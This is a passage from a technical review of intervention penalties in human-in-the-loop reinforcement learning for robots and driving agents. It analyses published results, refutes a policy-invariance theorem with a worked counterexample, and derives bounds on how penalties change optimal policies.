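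Liu and colleagues compared the corrected critic with that of HIL-SERL, an earlier system that stores human takeovers in the replay buffer and treats all steps alike. On the faulty stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task, and the corrected critic underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. The corrected critic had the larger error in four of the five tasks. Even so, underestimating the return on those stretches seems to have helped more than estimating it accurately would have.

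In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), robots receive only a success or failure signal at the end of an episode. If a human intervened, the signal applies only to the agent's steps after the last intervention, since the agent is not solely responsible for anything earlier. The method uses the human's steps as demonstrations. It therefore does not penalise good corrections when the episode later fails, but it also does not penalise the agent for needing an intervention.

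Some systems apply the penalty after the takeover has begun. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that an operator takes over by motion capture. Operators need time to adapt to the robot's posture, and in that time they hesitate or pull back a hand. *ROVE* applies a penalty of 500, the same as for a failed episode, when this adjustment ends. The adjustment then counts as part of the failure, and only the recovery that follows keeps a high value. In a whiteboard-erasing task, the success rate was 65% with this timing and 50% with the penalty at the start of the takeover, with the other settings equal. Each figure comes from 20 trials (13 successes against 10), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

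### The driving experiments

Wu and colleagues tested their full method, PHIL, in the driving simulator CARLA. In the first scenario, the car turns left from a side road into traffic that does not give way. The agent controls the pedals and a separate program steers. In the second, the car is boxed in on a congested highway. The agent steers and a separate program controls the speed.

During these training runs, a network stood in for the human. The team had trained it to imitate human driving recorded on a simulator with a steering wheel. It took control under the same conditions for every algorithm that used human help, so a fixed rule determined when it intervened, rather than a driver's judgement.

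The team ran each algorithm five times per scenario. In the left turn, PHIL needed fewer than 50 episodes to match the best final reward among the baselines, which the team reports as a gain in learning efficiency of over 700%. In the congestion scenario, it needed 220 episodes to match the best baseline on distance travelled before the episode ended, a gain of over 120%. The rewards in this comparison exclude the intervention penalty.

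Neither figure measures the effect of the penalty, because two of the three baselines also used one. The first adapts the 2018 navigation method and combines the penalty with imitation. The second adapts the method of Saunders and colleagues and uses the penalty without imitation. Only the third learned without human help. PHIL's lead over the first baseline must come mainly from how it replays human actions.

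The differences after training were small. Over 50 test runs of the left turn, the car covered an average of 21.3 metres with PHIL, against 20.4 and 20.9 with the two baselines that had human help. In congestion, it covered 80.2 metres with PHIL, against 79.3 and 76.3 with the baselines. With the model that simulated the human, it covered 20.7 metres in the left turn and 80.1 in congestion, so PHIL did at least as well as the model it learned from.

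Wu and colleagues also ran an ablation to test what the imitation loss, the replay rule and the penalty each contribute. They conclude that all three help and that the replay rule is crucial for final performance. They present the results as learning curves without numbers, so they do not quantify the penalty's contribution.

In a further test they replaced a third of the human model's actions with random ones. PHIL's distances hardly changed, the baseline with imitation lost 2.1% on average, and the one without imitation gained 3.6%. Bad corrections do less harm to an agent that does not copy the human. But the conditions for intervening were unchanged, so the simulated supervisor still stepped in at the right moments and made mistakes only afterwards. A supervisor with poor judgement would step in at the wrong moments, and the wrong states would be penalised.

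### Res-HIL on a real robot

The Res-HIL experiments measure the effect of a penalty more directly. The team trained a policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, froze it, and then trained a second network to add corrections to the policy's actions while a person supervised. The robot arm had to insert a peg, fit a vent lid in a prescribed order, and route a cable around a cylinder into a socket. The team trained each method three times and tested it from 50 starting positions. The final success rates were as follows.

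| Task | Frozen policy alone | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, hard | 28% | 94% | 96% |
| Vent lid | 44% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 0% | 100% |

The large gap on the cable tasks is probably due more to the frozen policy than to the penalty. HIL-SERL has to learn the whole movement during online training, whereas Res-HIL starts from a policy that already succeeds about half the time or more.

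In the ablation on the easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the intervention penalty, success was 92% when training stopped after 30 minutes, and the person still had to intervene regularly. Removing the imitation loss had a much larger effect, leaving success at 20%. Since an intervention reduces the agent's return by less than finishing one step late does, the penalty is very unlikely to have changed which behaviour was best on this task. It more likely helped the agent find that behaviour sooner.

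The team did not vary the size of the penalty, its decay or the cap on interventions, so the ablation does not show whether spreading the penalty over three steps works better than applying it all to the last one. The paper also describes the −2 for failed episodes as part of the same reward shaping but does not specify whether the ablation kept it, so some of the slowdown may come from removing it.

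## The published proof of policy invariance and where it breaks

According to a theorem in an appendix to Wu and colleagues' driving paper, the intervention penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the penalty, so a designer who relied on it could subtract 10 or 10,000 at each intervention without checking how that compares with the task reward.

The theorem is false as stated, and the map with two routes from S to G is a counterexample. The objections below follow from the paper's own equations, not from a published critique or correction.

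### The theorem and its two cases

The theorem's only condition is that the human is certain to intervene in the current state s_t whenever the next state s_{t+1} is unacceptable. Wu and colleagues conclude that, under this condition, adding the negative constant r_pen at each intervention does not affect which policies are optimal.

Their proof relies on potential-based shaping, so they only need to find a potential Φ whose shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) reproduces the penalty. They propose

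Φ(s) = r_pen/γ if s is unacceptable, and Φ(s) = 0 otherwise,

and check two cases:

1. The human intervenes in s_t, which they take to mean that s_{t+1} is unacceptable. Then F = γ · (r_pen/γ) − 0 = r_pen.
2. The human does not intervene, so s_{t+1} is acceptable. Then F = γ · 0 − 0 = 0.

These are the penalty rule's two values, r_pen at an intervention and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rule is potential-based and therefore covered by the 1999 theorem.

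On the two-route map, let N be the unacceptable state, with r_pen = −10 and γ = 0.9. The proposed potential is then −11.11 at N and 0 elsewhere, the same as in the refund example. Moving from S to N falls under the first case, which correctly gives −10, and moving from S to L₁ falls under the second, which correctly gives 0.

The first case needs slightly more than the theorem's condition, which requires an intervention before every unacceptable state but does not rule out interventions before acceptable ones. If a person intervened before an acceptable state, the potential-based term would be 0, but the rule would still subtract 10. This is easy to fix because Wu and colleagues assume in the main text that people intervene only when the agent behaves badly.

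### The missing refund

In both cases the proof sets Φ(s_t) to 0, which is correct only if the current state is acceptable. The agent can also start a step in an unacceptable state, so there are four kinds of transition to check.

| Current state | Next state | Potential-based term | Penalty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| acceptable | acceptable | 0 | 0 |
| acceptable | unacceptable | −10 | −10 |
| unacceptable | acceptable | +11.11 | 0 |
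| unacceptable | unacceptable | +1.11 | 0 |

The proof covers only the top two rows. When the agent leaves N for G, the next state is acceptable, so the human has no reason to intervene and the rule adds nothing to the reward. If the agent could wait in N, the human would object again, but this would continue the intervention that began one step earlier, and the rule penalises only the onset. Only one line of the published algorithm changes the reward. It applies the onset penalty, and no later line offsets it.

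Suppose the oversight is label-only, so that the agent really does enter N after the human objects. The supervisor objects every time the agent moves into N and at no other time, which satisfies the theorem's condition exactly. The two routes then have these returns from S:

| Route | No penalty | Potential-based term | Penalty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → N → G | 9 | −10 + 0.9 × 21.11 = 9 | −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1 |
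| S → L₁ → L₂ → L₃ → G | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

Adding the penalty changes the optimal route from the short one to the long one. The theorem is meant to hold for every task, so this counterexample refutes it.

With a penalty of 1, the short route in the counterexample is still optimal, so an intervention penalty does not always change the optimal policy. Wu and colleagues start their proof by claiming that only the potential-based form can preserve optimality, which overstates the 1999 theorem.

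### The human's action determines the next state

The theorem is meant to justify a method that uses takeover rather than labels. The human's action replaces the agent's, so s_{t+1} results from the human's action.

Suppose the agent chooses N at S and the human steers it to L₁ instead. The actual transition is S → L₁. Both states are acceptable, so the potential-based term is 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, but the rule subtracts 10 because an intervention began. The first case of the proof therefore gives the wrong value for a successful takeover, the event it was supposed to describe.

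The paper's main text conflicts with its appendix on this point. Wu and colleagues penalise only the onset of an intervention because, they argue, the states after a human takes over cannot count as unfavourable. But s_{t+1} is one of those states, and the proof in the appendix holds only if it is unacceptable.

A more charitable reading is that s_{t+1} means the state that would have followed if the human had done nothing. The theorem's condition then makes sense, since a driver brakes because of where the car is heading. But the proof still fails, because the shaping terms cancel along the path the agent actually takes, and that path never passes through N.

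A different potential would not help either. The transition S → L₁ carries no penalty when the agent chooses it, but a penalty of 10 when the human forces it. A potential-based term depends only on the two states, so it cannot be both 0 and −10 for the same transition.

The critic has the same difficulty because its only inputs are the state and the action, even though the replay buffer records who was in control. Suppose a table replaces the neural network, all records are sampled equally often during training, and the human forced half of the recorded moves from S to L₁. The estimate for that move would settle at 7.29 − 5 = 2.29, although the move is worth 7.29 when the agent chooses it on its own.

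One might try to repair this by adding the controller to the state. The onset rule needs that information anyway, because it compares the current controller with the one a step earlier. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that if a potential depends on extra information, one can claim policy invariance only for a process whose state includes that information.

The larger state makes the penalty a proper function of the transition, but not a potential-based one. The potential must be 0 at G. The rule adds nothing after the takeover at S, so calculating backwards from G gives a potential of 0 for every later state on that path. The takeover step subtracts 10, so −10 = 0.9 × 0 − Φ(S), which gives Φ(S) = 10. But the agent can also go from S to G through L₁ without any intervention. No step on that path carries a penalty, so the same calculation gives Φ(S) = 0.

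The penalty also changes which policies are optimal under takeover. If the human always redirects the agent from N to L₁, then without a penalty both moves the agent can propose at S are optimal, because both lead down the long route and return 7.29. With the penalty, proposing N returns −10 + 7.29 = −2.71, so only proposing L₁ remains optimal. A designer may well want this result, because the agent learns not to rely on being corrected, but the theorem excludes any change in the set of optimal policies.

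The main text describes the penalised state as the one in which the human takes over, which suggests another reading. Suppose the agent enters N unopposed, then the human takes control there and drives it to G. With a potential of −11.11 at N, the agent would lose 10 on entering N and gain 11.11 on the step where the human takes over. Under the rule, it instead loses nothing on entering and 10 at the takeover. The short route then returns 0.9 × (10 − 10) = 0, again less than 7.29.

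### When an unacceptable state ends the episode

The missing refund might seem harmless if every unacceptable state is terminal, as when a car crash ends the episode. No step then starts in an unacceptable state, so the cases in the bottom two rows of the first table never occur.

Policy invariance is guaranteed only if Φ is 0 at terminal states. If the human stops the run at N, then Φ(N) must be 0 and the penalty disappears. If Φ(N) stays at −11.11, the first case of the proof yields −10, but policy invariance is no longer guaranteed.

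With the original rewards, this error does not affect the choice of route, because the long route is better under stop oversight with or without a penalty.

The penalty does affect the choice if each move has a large negative reward. If each move gives −4 and reaching G still gives 10, a run that stops at N returns −4. The long route returns −4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −13.76 from its moves and 7.29 from the discounted reward at G, for a total of −6.47. Without a penalty, the agent does best to go to N and let the human stop it. A penalty of 10 lowers that return to −14, which makes the long route optimal.

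*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* proves a result for a related setting, where an intervention ends the episode and task rewards are never negative. If the agent always has an action that does not trigger an intervention, at least one optimal policy avoids interventions even without a penalty. With any penalty, every optimal policy avoids them. The penalty therefore rules out any otherwise optimal policy that sometimes triggers an intervention. This is intended, because the agent has to be safe after training, when nobody is there to intervene.

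### The limits that Wu and colleagues acknowledge

Wu and colleagues add two remarks to their theorem. The first is that it assumes a human whose judgement of each state never varies, so that Φ is a stable function of the state. The second is that this assumption is hard to satisfy in practice, because a person's accuracy changes with their mental and physical condition, different people judge the same situation differently, and people cannot accurately identify states that are images, as they are in the experiments. Each state in the experiments consists of two consecutive bird's-eye images of 45 by 80 pixels each, so the number of possible states is enormous.

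All three reasons concern the supervisor's reliability, but a more consistent human would not fix the proof. The supervisor in the calculations above objected to N every time and to nothing else, and the optimal policy still changed.

The driving experiments came close to providing such a human, because the network that stood in for the person took over under fixed conditions. But they still lacked the reward that should offset the penalty when the car leaves an unacceptable state. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 10, the potential of an unacceptable state would be −10.53. Moving from that state to an acceptable one should then have given the car a reward of 10.53, slightly more than the 10 it received for completing the whole manoeuvre.

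Varying judgement is also less of an obstacle than the remarks suggest. Bahrpeyma restates a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, which allows the potential to change at every step. The shaping term becomes

F_k = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s),

where k counts the steps. The agent leaves each state with the same version of the potential that applied when it arrived, so the terms still cancel. The potentials must stay bounded in a task that never ends, and the terminal potential must be 0 in one that does. If the changes depend on more than the time, for example on how tired the supervisor is, the guarantee holds only for a problem whose state includes that information.

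Suppose a supervisor objects to N in the morning but not in the afternoon. In a morning run, the agent loses 10 on entering N and receives 11.11 on leaving. In an afternoon run, it gets no penalty or refund. The short route returns 9 in both runs, so the supervisor's change of mind does not affect which route is optimal, as long as the program bases each refund on the penalty that applied when the agent entered N.

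## Conditions under which the optimal policy survives the penalty

On the two-route map, a penalty of 10 for entering N changes the best route because the best route runs through N. If the overseer objects to L₂ instead, again under label-only oversight, the short route still returns 9. The long route's return falls from 7.29 to 7.29 − 0.9c, where c is the penalty for entering L₂ on the second step. The short route therefore stays optimal however large c is. Wu and colleagues claimed that an optimal policy stays optimal under the penalty for any human who reliably objects to unacceptable states. The claim holds if there is also at least one optimal policy that the human never objects to.

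### When an optimal policy never triggers an intervention

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π from the task's start states, counting only the task reward. Let N(π) be the expected number of interventions it triggers, discounted in the same way as rewards, so that an intervention t steps into the run counts as γ^t. Label-only oversight does not affect the transitions, so a penalty of c per intervention changes the return to

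J′(π) = J(π) − c·N(π).

Now suppose that some optimal policy π* never triggers an intervention from the start states, which means N(π*) = 0. Then for every policy π and every c ≥ 0,

J′(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ J(π*) = J′(π*).

A penalty can only lower a return, no policy beats π* in the original task, and π* incurs no penalties. So no policy beats π* in the penalised task either.

If c is positive, every optimal policy of the penalised task is also optimal in the original task and triggers no interventions. To prove this, let π′ be any optimal policy of the penalised task. Then J′(π′) = J′(π*), so the quantities between them in the same chain must be equal too, which gives J(π′) = J(π*) and N(π′) = 0.

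This is weaker than policy invariance, because optimal policies that trigger interventions stop being optimal under the penalty. If the last move of the long route gave a reward of about 12.35 instead of 10, both routes would return 9, but with an overseer who objects to L₂, the penalty would leave only the short one optimal. The designer loses no return but has fewer optimal policies to choose from. The result also covers only the start states. If a fault puts a robot in a state that π* never visits, the penalty may change which action is best there, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of actions in every state.

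The proof holds for any penalty that never raises a return and is zero in runs without an intervention, regardless of which steps are penalised. The penalty can therefore apply to the onset of the intervention, to every step of it, or to the few steps before it.

The argument is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem about human overseers, but similar results exist. The closest is the result for stop oversight in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar step for penalties on failure. A policy that never fails incurs no penalty, so the best penalised return is at least as high as the best safe return. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats the case with no known task reward. If an intervention-free policy exists in that case, the problem reduces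 to a smaller one that contains only the states and actions such policies use.

The size of c makes no difference to the optimum here, but it matters when training stops early. Suppose the agent learns a policy π whose penalised return is within ε of the best. Then J(π) − c·N(π) ≥ J(π*) − ε, and since J(π) cannot exceed J(π*), N(π) is at most ε/c. With ε = 0.5, the policy may trigger up to 0.5 discounted interventions per run at c = 1, but no more than 0.05 at c = 10.

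### Takeover and the policy that relies on rescue

Under takeover, the return also depends on what the human does. Write J_H(π) for the expected task return when π proposes the actions and the human replaces some of them. Assume that the human knows nothing the agent cannot observe and takes only actions that the agent could also take. The two of them together then behave like a policy that the agent could have followed alone, so J_H(π) ≤ J(π*). If π* never triggers an intervention, the human never changes its actions, and J_H(π*) = J(π*). The chain becomes

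J_H(π) − c·N(π) ≤ J_H(π) ≤ J(π*) = J_H(π*) − c·N(π*),

and π* again stays optimal for every c.

Without a penalty, though, the agent may have no incentive to learn the task. Suppose that whenever the agent proposes L₁ at S, the human sends it to N instead. Proposing N and proposing L₁ both return 9, so a policy that relies on the human's correction ties with the optimal one. Once the human leaves, that policy takes the long route and returns 7.29. Any positive penalty c breaks the tie, because proposing L₁ then returns 9 − c.

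*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the same tie for a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. If the agent credits the unsafe action with the safe replacement's reward, an optimal policy can include unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training. The paper's alternative is to punish the unsafe action, but it warns that this does not guarantee the agent will be safe without the shield.

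The tie is harmless if the shield stays on after training. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, treat such a shield, which they call a safety filter, as part of the environment. Their filter intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure indefinitely. They prove that, without any penalty, a policy that is optimal with this filter earns as much as the best safe policy, provided the filter stays on after training. But the tie matters if supervision stops after training, as the people supervising usually intend.

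*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists several penalties that designers have tried to discourage reliance on a filter: constant penalties, penalties proportional to the size of the correction, and others specific to one kind of filter. If every correction reduces the reward, all of them break the tie between policies that rely on the filter and policies that don't, but a proportional penalty does so only weakly when the corrections are small.

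Even if the penalty breaks the tie in theory, the agent may not learn to manage without interventions. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a version of Snake, and some received −100 for each action that a shield blocked. After 270,000 training episodes, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield outperformed all those trained with one, including the penalised ones. The paper suggests that the shield may block actions too long before the actual danger for the agent to connect the two.

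The assumption about the human matters as well. Suppose the human can carry the agent from S straight to G, which the agent cannot do itself. Being carried gives the reward of 10 on the first step, so a policy that provokes this rescue returns 10 − c, against 9 for the short route. The agent does best to rely on the human until c exceeds 1. Extra information has the same effect, for example when a safety driver can see a cyclist whom the car's cameras miss. For π* to stay optimal, c must be at least

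(J_H(π) − J(π*)) / N(π)

for every policy π that triggers interventions. This is the return gained through the human's help, per discounted intervention.

### When the best policy does trigger interventions

Many overseers will sometimes object to the best policy too. Return to label-only oversight, and let π* be optimal in the original task and π′ in the penalised one. Since π′ does at least as well as π* once penalties count,

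J(π′) − c·N(π′) ≥ J(π*) − c·N(π*).

Rearranging gives a bound on the task return that the designer loses:

J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ c·(N(π*) − N(π′)).

The left side cannot be negative, so π′ never triggers more discounted interventions than π*. N(π′) is unknown before training, but it is at least zero, so the loss is at most c·N(π*). A designer can estimate this limit from the penalty and a guess at how often the overseer would object to good behaviour.

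Suppose the overseer on the map objects with probability q when the agent enters N. The short route then returns 9 − qc on average, and the agent switches to the long route when qc exceeds 1.71.

| q | c | Short route with penalty | Optimal route | Bound on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | short | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7 | long | 2 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | short | 0 | 0 |
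| 1 | 10 | −1 | long | 10 | 1.71 |

At c = 10, the route changes as soon as the overseer objects to more than 17.1% of the agent's moves into N. More generally, π* survives if no alternative saves interventions too cheaply. For every policy π with N(π) < N(π*), the penalty must satisfy

c ≤ (J(π*) − J(π)) / (N(π*) − N(π)),

the task return given up per intervention avoided.

In the last row of the table, the bound is far above the actual loss because avoiding N altogether costs only 1.71. There is a second limit that captures this. Let π₀ be the best policy that never triggers an intervention. Since π′ does at least as well as π₀ in the penalised task,

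J(π′) ≥ J(π₀) + c·N(π′) ≥ J(π₀).

The loss therefore never exceeds J(π*) − J(π₀), however large c is. The tighter bound is c·N(π*) when c is small and J(π*) − J(π₀) when c is large.

If every policy triggers some interventions, the same argument applies to the best policy among those with the lowest N. But a policy can also lower N by delaying interventions. With γ = 0.9, delaying an unavoidable intervention by ten steps reduces its discounted penalty by 65%, so a large c may teach the agent to stall.

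Under takeover, the bounds hold for returns measured with the human present, and π* is the best policy under that supervision. The bounds also extend to penalties of varying size if the expected total penalty replaces c·N. Capping the number of penalised interventions per episode, as in *Res-HIL*, therefore limits the loss. For example, if a designer penalises at most two interventions per episode, by 0.1 each, an optimal policy under the penalty loses at most 0.2 of task return.

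These bounds also follow from the definitions. For stop oversight, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* proves a related bound, in which the loss depends on how often the best policy would trigger an intervention.

### How large a penalty for failure has to be

Research on penalties for failure usually aims to change the optimal policy, rather than preserve it, if that policy would otherwise fail. The designer therefore needs to know how large the penalty must be.

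Massiani and colleagues show when the optimal policy survives the penalty in deterministic systems. The designer lists the failure states, such as a robot lying broken on the floor. A state is doomed if the agent has not yet failed but will fail whatever it does. The remaining states are safe. Massiani and colleagues assume that the agent fails within T steps of entering a doomed state. They prove that, for any penalty above some finite threshold p*, every optimal policy that starts in a safe state avoids failure and earns the highest return that any safe policy can earn, so raising the penalty further does not change the optimum.

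For discrete time steps, they give the threshold

p* = [ R_doomed · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

R_doomed is the highest reward per step in a doomed state. R_in is the lowest reward for a move that ends in a safe state, and R_out is the highest reward for a move that does not. V_min is the best safe policy's lowest value over all safe states. The bracket compares the most the agent could gain by giving up safety with the least it could earn by staying safe. Dividing by γ^T compensates for the delay before the penalty arrives. With γ = 0.9, this multiplies the penalty by 2.9 if failure takes 10 steps and by 194 if it takes 50. A penalty of this size is sufficient, but a smaller one may also work.

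In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward function gives it reward at a rate of 1 while it falls off the near edge. If crossing the shelf takes five units of time and rewards shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 for a fall that lasts one unit and 39 for a fall that lasts three. They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. This favours penalising a human's early intervention over waiting to penalise the crash.

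The task reward also affects the threshold. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded the agent in a simplified satellite model with γ = 0.6 only for reaching the desired equilibrium, any positive penalty for failure was enough, because doomed states lead to no reward. This resembles the case in which the optimal policy never triggers an intervention. When they instead gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near the right position, whatever its speed, the required penalty rose to 111. It was 136 with a reward function that instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use.

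The guarantee concerns the best safe policy, which may earn less than the original optimum. For example, if a designer treats N as a failure, the best safe policy is the long route, which earns less. Unlike a failure that ends the run, an intervention may let the run continue and earn more reward. Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to failures that let the run continue, if the threshold is raised to offset the later rewards.

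Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler formula that needs only the range of the rewards, r_min to r_max, and a limit of H steps on how long failure can take. After a failure, the agent receives −p at every step for ever. An action that makes failure inevitable earns at most r_max for H steps and −p from then on, whereas a safe action can earn at least r_min for ever. The safe action has the higher value if

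p > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the per-step penalty p must exceed 0.106, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 on failure. The algorithm updates p during training from the lowest and highest rewards it has observed.

Both results assume deterministic dynamics. When chance can cause failure whatever the agent does, the designer can only ask for the lowest possible probability of failure. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a penalty for this case of about

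(r_max − r_min) · D/κ.

D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and κ measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. As κ approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit. In the paper's four-state example, the agent loses 1 for each move, an unsafe end is one step away and the goal is two steps away. With no randomness, the formula gives a penalty of 2, which is correct because the agent loses 2 reaching the goal and must lose more than that at the unsafe end.

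A penalty smaller than the formula requires can still leave the optimal policy safe, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that it never does, whatever the task reward. If the last move to the goal gave 10 instead of costing 1, the safe route would return 9 and the unsafe one −1 with no special penalty, yet the formula would require a penalty of 22. An unnecessarily large penalty also lengthens training. In their experiments on a grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's moves, larger penalties led to slower convergence.

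No fixed penalty can reliably enforce a limit on risk that is above zero. Suppose a designer allows the agent to pass through N in one run out of ten. The best policy within that limit chooses N at random 10% of the time and returns 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 7.46. With a penalty below 1.71, the optimal policy always goes through N, and with a penalty above 1.71 it never does. At exactly 1.71, every mixture of the two routes has the same penalised return, so the agent has no incentive to choose N 10% of the time rather than at any other rate. Massiani and colleagues prove the same point with a two-state example where the only penalty that makes the right mixture optimal also makes constant failure optimal.

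## Using interventions without changing the optimal policy

If the designer's reward is accurate, a delivery robot with a nervous supervisor should still end up using the safe corridor. But the supervisor's objections can be useful, because early in training the robot behaves badly most of the time and most objections are justified. The designer wants them to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy.

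### Potentials that follow the objections

A program can count how often the overseer objects in each state and give a low potential to states with many objections. The potential then changes during training as the counts change. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that a changing potential still preserves the optimal policy, as long as the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the potential that applied when it arrived.

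When a robot leaves a state, the program must base the refund on the state's potential when the robot entered, even if that potential has since changed. Suppose several robots share one set of counts on the two-route map. One robot enters N when N's potential is −11.11 and loses 10. Before it leaves, reports from the other robots raise the potential to −5. If the program then refunds 5 instead of 11.11, the short route returns −10 + 0.9 × (10 + 5) = 3.5, and the long route looks better at 7.29.

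Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge before the agent can, although other researchers had argued that this was necessary. They illustrated this with random potentials that never converged. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one is not equivalent to a choice of initial Q-values, so an objection late in training can still redirect the agent's exploration.

An overseer usually objects to an action, though, and a potential over states cannot separate two actions that lead to the same place. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003) extends the potential to pairs of states and actions. The shaping term becomes

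F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The shaped Q-value is now Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), which shifts different actions by different amounts. To recover the original ranking, the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back before it compares actions.

This form is easy to misuse. If the designer sets Φ to −10 for going from S to N and to 0 elsewhere, the agent receives a reward of 0 + 10 = 10 for the move the overseer dislikes. The overseer's objection works as intended only when the agent adds the −10 back. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem with encouragement, where a potential of 1 for a good action produces an immediate reward of −1.

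### A flawed conversion of arbitrary advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted people to state the extra reward directly and have a program find the potential. Let R_adv(s,a) be the advice, for example −10 for an action the human objects to. The program learns a second table Φ alongside the Q-values, with the advice's sign reversed:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[ −R_adv(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ],

where β is a step size. At each step the agent receives the shaping term γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), with Φ(s′,a′) taken after the update. Once Φ has settled, this term equals R_adv on average. The agent therefore receives the advice the human gave. According to the paper, it can also ignore Φ when it chooses actions, provided that every entry of Φ started at zero.

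Those two properties cannot both hold for every kind of advice. If the advice on the two-route map is −10 for going from S to N, Φ settles at 10 for that move and at 0 for all others. The shaping term is then −10 for entering N and 0 for leaving it, so it acts as a plain penalty that is never offset. The short route's return is −1, so the agent takes the long one.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. The original derivation adds up the shaping terms from the first step of training, which leaves the initial value Φ₀. From any later step t, the sum leaves the current value Φ_t. To recover the original ranking, the agent must therefore add Φ_t(s,a) to each Q-value. On the map this gives −1 + 10 = 9 for N, and the short route is best again.

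Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid, where reaching the goal earned 1 and a simulated expert gave 1 for every move away from it. Once Φ has settled, an agent beside the goal can earn 1 by stepping onto it, which ends the episode, or earn 1 by stepping away and still collect the goal reward later. Over 50 runs, the agent with the corrected rule converged to the optimal policy, but the agent with the original conversion did not, even when it explored more at the start.

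Harutyunyan and colleagues had missed the problem because they tested only good advice. On a 20-by-20 grid, they rewarded moves to the right and downwards, towards the goal. When they added this reward directly, the agent found a loop that let it collect the reward repeatedly, and it got worse at reaching the goal. With the conversion, the agent learned faster than one without advice.

The correction removes that benefit. When the expert on the small grid encouraged moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative for the recommended actions. The agent's Q-values reflect earlier, less negative values of Φ, so adding back the latest value makes the recommended actions look worse than they are.

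### Letting the advice fade

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). It leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the reversed advice, as before, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a number the designer chooses. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent acts on the task reward alone.

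On the two-route map, an objection of −10 to entering N gives the short route a score of 9 − 10ξ. An agent that already has accurate Q-values takes the long route until ξ drops below 0.171, which happens in episode 84 if C = 100. The unjustified objection lowers the agent's return by 1.71 in each of the first 83 episodes and does not affect it afterwards.

In the experiments, PIES reached the optimal policy on the small grid despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice on that grid, and clearly faster on the 20-by-20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the quality of the advice: 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer with an untested supervisor doesn't know which to choose. Because the advice fades, the agent also ignores objections late in training, when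 it may be reaching difficult situations for the first time.

### Repaying the penalty later

The designer can keep the penalty in the reward and cancel it afterwards. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, developed this approach for *intrinsic motivation*, the bonuses that programs give agents for exploring. The agent receives the extra reward as usual until the last step of the episode. The program then subtracts everything it has paid out, scaled up to make good the discounting. If the extra reward at step n was F_n and the last step is step T, the agent receives

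−(F₀/γ^T + F₁/γ^(T−1) + … + F_{T−1}/γ)

at the end, in addition to the task reward. Any extra reward due on the last step itself is dropped.

This preserves the optimal policy as long as episodes end and the extra reward at each step does not depend on later actions. At any point, the extra rewards still to come, including the final correction, then add up to an amount fixed by the past, so the agent's next action cannot change it. An intervention penalty meets the second condition because it depends on what the agent has done so far.

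If the agent enters N, receives a penalty of 10 and then reaches G, the program adds 10/0.9 = 11.11 to the reward on the last step, as a potential would. If the human ends the episode at N, the penalty falls on the last step and disappears. The method is therefore useless under stop oversight when only the first intervention counts.

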